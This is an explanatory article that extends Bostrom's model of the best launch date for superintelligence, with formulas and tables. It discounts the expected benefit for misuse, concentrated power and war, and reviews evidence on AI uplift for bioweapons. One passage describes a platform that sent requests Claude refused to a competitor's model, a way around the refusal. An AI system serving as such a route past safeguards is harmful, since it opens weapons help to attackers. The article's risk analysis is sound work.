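# How misuse, concentrated power and war reduce the expected benefits of faster general AI

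## What do estimates of the cost of delay count, and what do they assume?

The cost of delay is the expected benefit that people lose when general AI arrives a year later than it could have. General AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all intellectual work, including superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. If such systems would cure cancer and heart disease, their arrival a year earlier would save the people who otherwise die of those diseases in the last year before the cures.

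About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk that superintelligence might kill everyone, and asks how much of that risk is worth accepting. Counted in lives, the loss from delay is at most 62 million a year. It would be that large only if AI could prevent every death, including deaths from accidents and violence. The AI would also have to be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers or users intend. And the treatments would have to reach the people who are dying, which alignment does not guarantee, because the definition doesn't specify whose intentions the AI serves or whether those intentions are good.

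### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass. The patient may die during the operation, but will die somewhat later without it. If the operation works, the patient gains many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the common one with Russian roulette because declining surgery, unlike declining to play roulette, does not keep a person safe.

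Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist in the future, and it can lead to very different advice. In 2003, Bostrom used the impersonal view to argue that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The 2026 paper leaves that view for later work.

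The simplest version of the model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Worldwide life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faces that risk every year and never ages can expect another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy whenever

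(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that holds for any x below about 97%. Put the other way round, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more, on average, than 40 years for certain.

The threshold is high mostly because of the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers medicine that adds only 20 years, leaving people with 60 years to live. The acceptable risk then drops to about 33%, or to about 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it. These thresholds are still high, but they apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching, so they are little use to somebody who could wait five years for a safer system.

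### Choosing a date

So Bostrom lets people wait. Before the launch everyone faces a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, which is 1/1,400. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks by a constant fraction each year as safety research advances, at a continuous rate r. For a launch after t years, average remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

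The part before the plus sign is the time people live while they wait. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting pays for as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths that happen in the meantime, and the best date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if that comes out at zero or less.

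Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Under the formula, the best choice is to launch at once if the starting risk is 5%, wait about eight months if it is 20%, and wait a little over nine years if it is 50%. The wait is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. Long delays are best at rates in between, except when the risk is extreme and safety work achieves almost nothing, in which case the best choice is never to launch.

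Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Applying a time discount rate, which makes each later year of life count for less, generally makes the best launch date later, because it shrinks the value of distant centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch is much better than life before it, the best date is earlier. People who care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth should be more cautious. The most practical variation, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", divides the wait into the periods before and after a deployable system exists. Researchers learn much more about safety once they can study the real system, so a pause of months or a few years at that point is often worthwhile, even where slowing down earlier is not.

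The model overstates the harm of waiting because it spreads deaths evenly over time. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a world of about 8.2 billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. The model gets the average of 40 remaining years right, but most people now alive will die in old age, decades from now. With something close to actual death rates in the formula, the eight-month wait in the example above becomes about ten years. Bostrom's qualitative pattern still holds, but the particular dates are sensitive to the assumed death rate.

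Nobody can set the date when general AI arrives, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm. He therefore concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### What counts as success

In the model, the launch either kills everyone or gives everyone alive the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of doom also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so the model can include a partial catastrophe. It doesn't include a partial success, because it assumes that reach, the share of people who receive the benefits of aligned general AI, is 100% from the moment of launch.

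Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer earlier launch dates than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. The old and the sick have less time to wait for a safer launch, while the poor and the miserable have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right. Populations in poor countries are younger, but he finds that people there still have fewer years left on average because their lives are shorter. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off therefore has a further reason to favor speed.

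The case that an early launch helps the poor holds only if the benefits reach them. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads in AI might gain more than citizens of other countries, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionately. He puts these questions outside the paper's scope, which is reasonable but leaves the case for the poor without that premise. A sixty-year-old woman in a poor country is the kind of person an early launch helps, provided that treatment reaches her. If it never does, a successful launch does not lengthen her life, and any chance that the launch kills her is pure loss. Counting only her own years of life, she should accept no risk.

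Bostrom's working paper treats misuse and war as risks of waiting. He notes that systems just short of general AI could spread the means to make bioweapons, lead to swarms of armed drones, or raise the stakes between states until a major war breaks out. He treats this as a possible rise in the death rate before launch, and so as a reason to keep any pause short. After launch, he expects aligned superintelligence to help people avoid wars and counter new weapons. It may well do so, but the definition of alignment doesn't rule out one government using an aligned system to win a war, and the model has no term for that.

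### Amodei's forecast

Two years earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had described the benefits much more fully in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), though he did not calculate a cost of delay. He imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. The results might include prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in deaths from cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

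A lifespan of 150 years would be radical, but it is far more modest than 1,400 years. It would leave the average person about 120 more years, which would lower Bostrom's now-or-never threshold from 97% to about two-thirds. Amodei adds that people who reach 150 might live to see medicine that extends their lives further, though he thinks biology may not permit this.

Amodei asks whether everyone will have access to the benefits. Income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he is less confident that AI can close gaps like that than that it can invent cures. He is optimistic partly because vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox and mobile phones spread through Africa without charity. Some new treatments, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once, may also be easier to deliver than old ones. He guesses, without a calculation, that "maybe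 50%" of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and says that this would take a huge effort and is not guaranteed. He is more hopeful about access within rich countries, because markets tend to bring prices down and voters will demand it. He therefore argues for broad sharing and also makes it a condition of the good outcome.

The cost of delay depends heavily on whether the other half arrives late or never arrives. If it arrives ten years later, the cost of a year's delay hardly changes, because moving the launch back a year moves the whole schedule back a year, for the poor as well as the rich. (A time discount rate would shrink the later benefits somewhat.) If it never arrives, the deaths it would have prevented no longer count toward the cost. Slow spread and permanent exclusion can look alike in the first few years.

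Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health, and he notes that it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it to secure military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support. Under this plan, whether a government supported the coalition would affect when its people received medical advances from AI.

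### Claims that slowing AI costs lives

Public arguments about the cost of delay usually don't include a model. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (quoted in 404 Media). The manifesto also holds that free markets lift people out of poverty and are the most effective way to support technology (Fortune, 2023). Its assumption that the benefits will be widely shared therefore rests on a general trust in markets. The spread of mobile phones gives that trust some support, but people dispute whether it should extend to a technology that a handful of companies or governments might control.

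A Townhall columnist made a narrower claim in *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), warning that an AI slowdown could leave patients with missed insights and late diagnoses. The evidence is mostly about specialised tools, such as software that flags sepsis early or reads a heart trace, and the columnist counts 1,614 AI devices that American regulators had authorised by June 2026. The columnist also complains that people lump such tools together with the most powerful general models. The difference between them weakens the column as an argument about general AI, because a slowdown confined to the most powerful models could leave the specialised tools unaffected. The columnist assumes that the benefits will reach patients once regulation and distrust are out of the way.

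The column was a reply to Amodei, who had by then called for a slower pace himself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Though he still holds that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, he now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. At 62 million deaths a year, AI could prevent at most 60 to 125 million deaths during such a delay, and the true figure would approach that only if AI prevented every death from the day it arrived. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with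 Amodei, while President Trump called the warnings a hoax and pointed to competition with China.

### What the critics say is missing

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes both Bostrom and Amodei. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want, although many people care about future generations and would refuse the gamble. He also finds no mention of consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom can fairly answer that he said in advance that he was taking a person-affecting view, which he offered as one of several perspectives. The objection about consent is harder to answer, because Bostrom's model averages over people who would choose differently.

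Others have complained that visions like Amodei's pass over misuse, rivalry between states and concentrated power, and assume a degree of cooperation that governments have not managed on easier problems. This is only half fair to *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei set out to describe what happens if everything goes right and still expressed many doubts about governance. Häggström himself notes that the follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, has chapters on misuse and on the concentration of power. Amodei writes there that it is "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for such power. The complaint does hold against anyone who takes the benefits from the first essay but ignores the risks in the second, because an expected benefit depends on how likely the benefit is as well as how large.

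Some readers of Bostrom's paper questioned the assumption that everyone would get the longer life. They described an outcome worse than death, in which the powerful align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude. Bostrom's model cannot represent this outcome because it always assigns a positive value to life after a successful launch. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a milder and more general argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress creates, but that others, such as agreeing to share power, need work before it arrives.

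Four dangers in particular can take away benefits that Bostrom's successful launch includes:

- Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to kill or harm on a very large scale.
- Captured gains are benefits that stay with the owners of AI, or with a few countries, and do not reach most people.
- Authoritarian lock-in is rule by one person or a small group that AI makes so secure that it could last indefinitely.
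- Great-power war is war between the most powerful states, such as the United States and China.

A danger's discount is the share by which it lowers the expected benefit of general AI. It is unrelated to the time discount rate. Engineered plagues, dictatorships and world wars could also happen without general AI, so the discount counts only the risk beyond the baseline risk, which is what people would face over the same years if general AI were never built.

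## How does a chance of a bad outcome change the cost of a year's delay?

Suppose a company builds an aligned AI and its owners keep the cures it finds for themselves. Everyone else misses a benefit but is no worse off than if nobody had built the AI. If somebody instead uses the AI to make a plague, the plague kills people who would otherwise have lived for decades, so they lose those years as well as the benefit.

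A bad outcome after an aligned launch can do three things:

- It can withhold the benefits, so that people live as they do now.
- It can spoil the benefits, so that people live longer but in worse conditions.
- It can add harm, so that people die who would have lived.

One danger can do several of these at once. A war might kill millions of people and leave the survivors without the cures.

### The discount formula

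In Bostrom's model, everyone who survives the launch lives about 1,400 more years. The extension below and the figures derived from it are this reference's own.

Let q be the chance that a danger strikes after an aligned launch, counting only what general AI adds to the baseline risk. Let v be what a person's remaining life is worth if the danger strikes, measured in years of life as people live it now. The average over all outcomes in which the AI is aligned is then

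L = (1 − q) × 1,400 + q × v

Someone who would have 40 years without general AI gains L − 40 from an aligned launch, where the original model has a gain of 1,360. The discount is the share of the 1,360 that is lost:

D = (1,400 − L)/1,360 = q × (1,400 − v)/1,360

If the danger is that nobody gets the cures, v is 40 and the discount equals the probability, so a 10% chance gives a 10% discount. If the danger is that everyone dies at once, v is zero and a 10% chance gives a 10.3% discount. The two discounts are close only because 40 years is so much less than 1,400. If success brings only 120 more years of life, as Amodei forecasts, a 10% chance that everyone dies gives a 15% discount.

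| What the danger does | Discount at a 10% chance, if success brings 1,400 years | Discount at a 10% chance, if success brings 120 years |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the benefits | 10% | 10% |
| Kills everyone at once | 10.3% | 15% |
| Makes the long life as bad as it could have been good | 20.6% | 30% |

An outcome that only withholds the benefits can reduce their expected value by at most 100%. One that adds harm or spoils the benefits can push the discount above 100%, at which point people would be better off without general AI. For a danger that kills everyone, this happens when its probability exceeds 97% in the 1,400-year case, or 67% in the 120-year case. These match the now-or-never thresholds for misalignment because existing people lose the same amount whether a plague or a misaligned AI kills them. A danger that would leave people with lives as bad as the promised ones are good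 cancels the expected benefit at a probability of about 49% in the 1,400-year case, or 33% in the 120-year case.

Spoiled benefits are the hardest to value. Readers of Bostrom's paper disagreed even about whether v would be positive. In reply to the fear of permanent servitude, one reader imagined a ruler who gives everybody eternal life in comfort and brainwashes them into gratitude, and thought this "not ideal" but much better than a world with death and suffering. The formula works with either a positive or a negative v, so it can't settle the disagreement. It also adds up years in a way that many people would reject. It counts 1,400 years at a tenth of today's quality as 140 ordinary years, more than three times what people have now, but someone might reasonably refuse that trade.

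A risk of extinction weighs far more heavily against faster growth if extra consumption soon adds little to people's welfare. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much of that risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth. They measure the benefit in consumption instead of years of life, and in their preferred version no amount of consumption can lift welfare above a fixed ceiling. In the most cautious case they try, welfare at any moment is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. For illustration, someone who consumes ten times the subsistence level already has a welfare of 0.9 out of a possible 1. Unlimited wealth would add 0.1, while death would take away 0.9, so a 10% chance of death would cancel the whole benefit. This calculation leaves out longer life, which is most of what Bostrom counts. The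 two approaches weigh a risk of death differently largely because they count different benefits from AI.

Growiec and Prettner use a stricter definition of alignment, which requires the AI's goals to be compatible with humanity's long-run flourishing. This definition rules out most of the dangers discussed here. They acknowledge that they leave out deliberate misuse and that the total risk is therefore greater than the risk they analyse.

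L is an average over people as well as over outcomes. L is 720 whether there is a 50% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years or a certainty that half of humanity does. A reader of Bostrom's paper raised the extreme possibility that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get the long life. Average remaining life would then rise by about four hours, and a 1-in-80,000 chance of killing everyone would cancel the gain.

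Another reader asked whether it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the simple model treats that the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom replied that the model is not meant to show what is acceptable and does not account for distribution, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The discount does not account for distribution either, because it measures how much people lose on average, regardless of who loses.

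### The price of one year

Consider first an AI that is certain to be aligned. If the launch moves back a year, each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying before it and missing L years. Everyone else still gets L years afterwards, and has had one more year of life as it is now. The delay therefore costs each person, on average,

L/40 − 1 years

At an L of 1,400 that is 34 years, and at 720 it is 17. The formula is equivalent to 34 × (1 − D), so a discount reduces the loss from delay by the same percentage. At a discount of 100% people lose nothing from the delay, and above 100% they gain from it.

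The figure of 34 years is too high because Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, when about 0.76% do. With the true rate, the first year of delay loses nearly 10 years of life per person. A 50% discount for withheld benefits reduces that to about 5, though the percentage is more reliable than the number of years.

Misalignment risk can turn the cost of a year's delay into a gain. Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of what remains each year. With the original value of L, waiting a year loses 16.5 years of life per person, because people die before a launch that might have gone well, but saves about 36 years by making a good launch more likely. If L is 720, waiting loses 8 years and saves about 18. The net gain falls from about 19 years to about 10, so waiting is still the better choice.

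### Lower stakes and a different date

With L in place of 1,400, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − 1/L)]

where p₀ is the starting risk of misalignment, r is the continuous rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ is the death rate of 1/40. A fall of 5% a year makes r about 0.051. The table keeps the starting risk at 50% and changes only the discount.

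| Discount | Average life after an aligned launch (L) | Cost of a year's delay if the AI is certain to be aligned | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,400 years | 34 years | 8.8 years |
| 50% | 720 years | 17 years | 9.4 years |
| 75% | 380 years | 8.5 years | 10.4 years |
| 90% | 176 years | 3.4 years | 13.3 years |
| 98.5% | 60 years | 6 months | 29.7 years |

Halving the benefit halves the loss from a year's delay but moves the best date later by only a little more than six months, because a fixed discount reduces both what waiting loses and what it saves. At the best date in the first row, another year's wait would lose 22.9 years of life per person and save the same amount. If L is cut to 720 with everything else unchanged, the wait loses 11.3 years and saves 11.8. The two amounts no longer match exactly because people also get a year of ordinary life while they wait, and that year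 is worth as much as before. It hardly matters when L is hundreds of years, but it matters a great deal once L has fallen to 60, when the best wait is about 30 years.

A planner who overlooked the 50% discount would expect a benefit of about 734 years instead of 362, but would still choose nearly the best launch date. They would launch after 8.8 years instead of 9.4, and the average person would lose about 39 days of life as a result. With L at 60, though, waiting 8.8 years would lose most of the benefit, which is only 6.4 years per person even on the best date.

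Sometimes the discount does not change the best launch date. If misalignment risk starts at 20% and falls 5% a year, launching at once is the best choice under the original model until the discount passes about 95%. In a now-or-never choice, a 50% discount lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 94%.

This insensitivity comes from the size of the promised benefit, so it is weaker under a more modest forecast. If success brings 120 years instead of 1,400, the best wait in the table's example is 16.1 years with no discount and 21.8 years with a 50% discount. Someone who expects good medicine but no end to ageing has more reason to consider these dangers when choosing the date.

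The lower stakes still matter for decisions that trade faster AI against something whose value hasn't fallen. A government might be asked to spend money on faster AI that it could spend on malaria nets, or to weaken a safeguard against fraud to save a year. Saving the year is worth half as much as before, so the case for either choice is weaker.

### The role of the time discount rate

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. With a time discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years without general AI are worth about 18. Success is then less than twice as good as life as it is now, down from 35 times as good without discounting.

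That makes the best date much more sensitive to the dangers. Write ρ for the time discount rate and Lρ for the average worth of life after an aligned launch once the rate has been applied. The formula is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ + ρ − 1/Lρ)]

In the same example as before, with misalignment risk starting at 50% and falling 5% a year, a half chance that people live as now has these effects:

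| Time discount rate | Best wait if everyone benefits | Best wait with a 50% chance of life as now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years |
| 1.5% | 12.3 years | 18.8 years |
| 3% | 15.3 years | 23.9 years |
| 5% | 18.6 years | 28.7 years |

At a time discount rate of 3%, the danger adds more than eight years to the wait, compared with about half a year without time discounting. A much smaller danger is also enough to change the decision. If misalignment risk starts at 20%, launching at once is best at the 3% rate only while the discount for the danger stays below about 20%, compared with 95% without time discounting.

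Much therefore depends on whether 3% is a reasonable rate. Economists often use such rates partly because people might die before they can enjoy a later benefit. Bostrom's model already counts deaths separately, so the rate in it reflects only impatience. At 3%, a year of life fifty years from now is worth less than a quarter of a year today, even to someone certain to be alive for it. Some people may feel that way about their own lives, but it is a strong assumption to make for everyone. A reader who rejects it should give more weight to the first row of the table than to the third.

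Bostrom found that if life is better after the launch, time discounting can bring the best launch date forward instead of delaying it, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement. With life twice as good after the launch and a 50% misalignment risk that falls 10% a year, he puts the best wait at 7.7 years for a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years for a rate of 5%.

A higher time discount rate can shorten the best wait before launch, but a chance that the benefits are withheld can reverse that effect. If life after success is twice as good and the misalignment risk falls 5% a year, raising the discount rate from zero to 3% shortens the best wait from 8.5 years to 5.7. If half of aligned launches leave life as it is now, the same increase lengthens the wait from 8.8 years to 10.5. If life after success is ten times as good, the benefit is so large that the chance of it being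 withheld has little effect on the launch date. At a 3% discount rate, that chance lengthens the best wait from about five months to a year and a half.

The discount rate also affects how much a late catastrophe matters. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI whose goals are good at first may still lead to disaster later, for instance through side effects that build up as the economy grows. Suppose a catastrophe is certain to kill everyone a hundred years after the launch. Without time discounting, existing people would lose 96% of the benefit. They would keep the rest because most of them would have died sooner without the AI. With a 3% discount rate, they would lose about 10%. Growiec and Prettner also consider humanity's whole future. They find that without time discounting, a future without extinction has infinite value and so is better than any future that ends. With a positive discount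 rate, early growth can be worth having even if extinction is certain to follow.

### Dangers that change during the wait

If the danger is the same whenever general AI is launched, delay postpones it along with the benefits but doesn't reduce it. If the danger shrinks during the delay, that is a further reason to wait, but it has to shrink fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

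Suppose that the AI is certain to be aligned but launching it carries some other risk of killing everyone. If that risk is 10% and falls by 5% of its value each year, waiting one year lowers it to 9.5%. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year before they can benefit, so waiting does more harm than good. Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 32%, where a 5% reduction in it is large enough to outweigh the deaths.

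More generally, if the discount D falls at a continuous rate s, waiting pays while

D > m₀/(m₀ + s)

If the danger falls by 5% a year, the right-hand side is about 33%. A danger that withholds the benefits reaches that discount at a probability of 33%, and a lethal one at 32%. One that makes the long life as bad as it could have been good reaches it at only 16%. These probabilities are much lower if the danger falls faster. If people could halve a lethal danger every year, it would be worth waiting for them to do so at any probability above about 3%.

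These thresholds for delay are much too high for the present world, again because the model has too many people dying during the wait. With the actual death rate of 0.76%, a lethal danger that falls 5% a year justifies at least a short delay once it exceeds about 12%.

Time discounting changes how likely a danger must be to justify waiting, and the direction of the change depends on the danger. In the original model, a discount rate of 3% a year lowers this threshold from 32% to about 23% for a lethal danger that falls 5% a year. For a danger that withholds the benefits, it raises the threshold from 33% to 52%. An impatient person cares more about dying soon than about missing distant centuries, so they have more reason to wait for a safer launch and less reason to wait for a fairer one.

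A steady fall of 5% a year is a simplification, because a pause may achieve more at some stages of development than at others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of the same length at different dates. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, which favours a later pause. Lessons from an early pause may also lose value as the systems change. If each unit of growth in capability makes half of the remaining lessons obsolete, a quarter are left after two units. But an early pause gives some protection against hazards that arrive before a later one would begin. Though the model concerns safety research in general, work on defences against engineered plagues would also lose value as systems change, and some of it might be out of date by the time of the launch.

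People are still exposed to misuse during a delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models when to release AI systems that anyone can download and run. It weighs a yearly cost of delay against harm from misuse, and counts the harm that builds up before release separately from the harm that follows it. In the model, the yearly benefits and the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse both change at release, so a delay postpones both changes. The model also applies a time discount rate to later harm, so postponing an attack makes it count for less, even if it is just as likely and just as deadly when it comes. Someone who thinks a death next decade is as bad as a death this year should not count this as a benefit of delay.

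A danger that grows during a delay is a reason to launch sooner. One example has misalignment risk starting at 50% and falling 5% a year, with no time discounting, plus a separate chance, initially 10%, that an aligned launch leads to everyone's death. The best wait is 8.9 years if that separate chance stays fixed, 10.7 years if it also falls by 5% a year, and 4 years if it rises by one percentage point for every year of delay, perhaps because rival states use the time to arm.

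The danger might also come before the launch. If the yearly death rate doubled for as long as people waited, the best wait in the original example would drop from 8.8 years to about six months. Bostrom also doubled the rate in his more detailed model, starting when a deployable system exists, and found a fairly modest effect because most of the best pauses in that model were already short.

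## How much could catastrophic misuse take away?

A few people would use an aligned AI to kill on a very large scale if they could, but most have never had the means. Making a biological weapon takes years of specialist training, or a team that has it, and hardly anyone with that training wants to start an epidemic. An AI with the same expertise could make it available to anyone with a computer, and the danger would then grow even if no more people wanted to kill.

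Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly pathogen if they could. If 10,000 people have the skills to make such a pathogen, there is about a 1% chance that the group includes anyone who would release it. If 100 million people have the skills, the group would include about 100. These numbers are invented, and many would-be attackers would fail because they couldn't get materials or because the police caught them. Still, the number of possible attackers grows in proportion to the number of people with the skills.

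An AI trained to refuse dangerous requests still counts as aligned, because it follows its developers' intentions instead of the user's. But refusals offer little protection if an attacker can use another capable system that doesn't refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, warns that developers cannot recall a model after releasing it for download, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model they can't download.

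Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in countries where the company does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The customers were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, but an attacker could use the same route. Safeguards can also fail by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

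### Expected deaths

If misuse of general AI has a 1% chance of killing one billion people, the expected toll is 10 million deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, so that toll equals 59 days of deaths at the current rate. An AI that prevented every death from the day it arrived would have to arrive 59 days earlier to offset the expected toll. If it prevented only half of all deaths, it would have to arrive 118 days earlier.

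| Chance of the attack | It kills 100 million | It kills 1 billion | It kills all 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 expected deaths (14 hours of present mortality) | 1 million (6 days) | 8.2 million (48 days) |
| 1% | 1 million (6 days) | 10 million (59 days) | 82 million (16 months) |
| 10% | 10 million (59 days) | 100 million (19 months) | 820 million (13 years) |

Fifty-nine days is a small part of what general AI might offer. If success brings 1,400 years of life, a 1% chance of losing a billion people reduces the expected benefit by only about 0.13%. If success brings 120 years, the reduction is about 0.18%.

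Those figures describe a danger that people face once. If the means of mass murder stayed within easy reach and the same 1% chance came round every year, the discount in the 1,400-year case would be about 65%. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills one person in eight adds 0.12 percentage points to the 0.07% yearly risk of death, so average remaining life falls to about 520 years. The discount is smaller in the 120-year case, at about 19%, because people there would die of other causes much sooner.

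The calculation also assumes that the survivors still get the benefits. If an attack killed a billion people and set medicine back five years, about 270 million of the survivors would die during those five years at today's death rate. At a 1% chance of attack, that adds 16 days' worth of deaths to the original 59.

Extinction would kill about eight times as many people now alive as an attack that killed a billion. Its probability needs a separate estimate because an attack that can kill a billion people can't necessarily kill everyone. In an epidemic, people avoid one another, some are immune, and the disease may never reach remote communities. To kill everyone, an attacker would probably need several weapons or have to keep hunting down survivors, and fewer people would want to do that than would want to kill a great many enemies. Extinction also rules out recovery and, for anyone who counts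 future generations, the loss includes all of them.

There is little evidence on how likely misuse is to cause extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. They made those forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and the separate categories for biology and AI don't clearly cover biological threats that AI makes worse.

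### What AI adds in a laboratory

The largest experiment on whether AI can turn novices into capable biologists is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial does not cause disease. The trial gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

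Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others), and more of them reached nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

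So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The participants also had an easier job than an attacker would, because the laboratory was already equipped and they never had to join the steps into one project. The result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virus-makers, but much weaker evidence about late-2026 models or people who already have some training.

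### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic now treats its leading models as potentially able to help people with only a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds for this risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help such people make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic harm, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier to new kinds of weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution because certainty is difficult, and judges that it falls short of CB-2. Anthropic considers the remaining CB-1 risk low with its safeguards in place, but "still not negligible".

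Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge, while human experts averaged 0.22. But specialists who worked with the model found that it seldom produced new ideas, sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten, and presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Knowledgeable users tended to catch the errors, while other users carried them forward. This may help explain why models can beat experts on written tests but still give novices little help in a laboratory.

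The CB-2 judgment has become harder to make. In June, Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" for Mythos 5, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, it concluded that Mythos 5.2, like Mythos 5, had not crossed the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what score would have changed it. He quotes Anthropic's finding that graders estimated the teams' biology work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Improvement has been gradual so far, and he doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

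General AI would very probably cross CB-2, because it could match the work of rare weapons experts. Attackers would still have to get past its safeguards, and to obtain and handle the physical materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it hard to judge how much those material barriers still hold attackers back. Tests of current models are therefore a better guide to how soon the danger might arrive than to how large it will be once general AI exists.

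### Forecasts of epidemics

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

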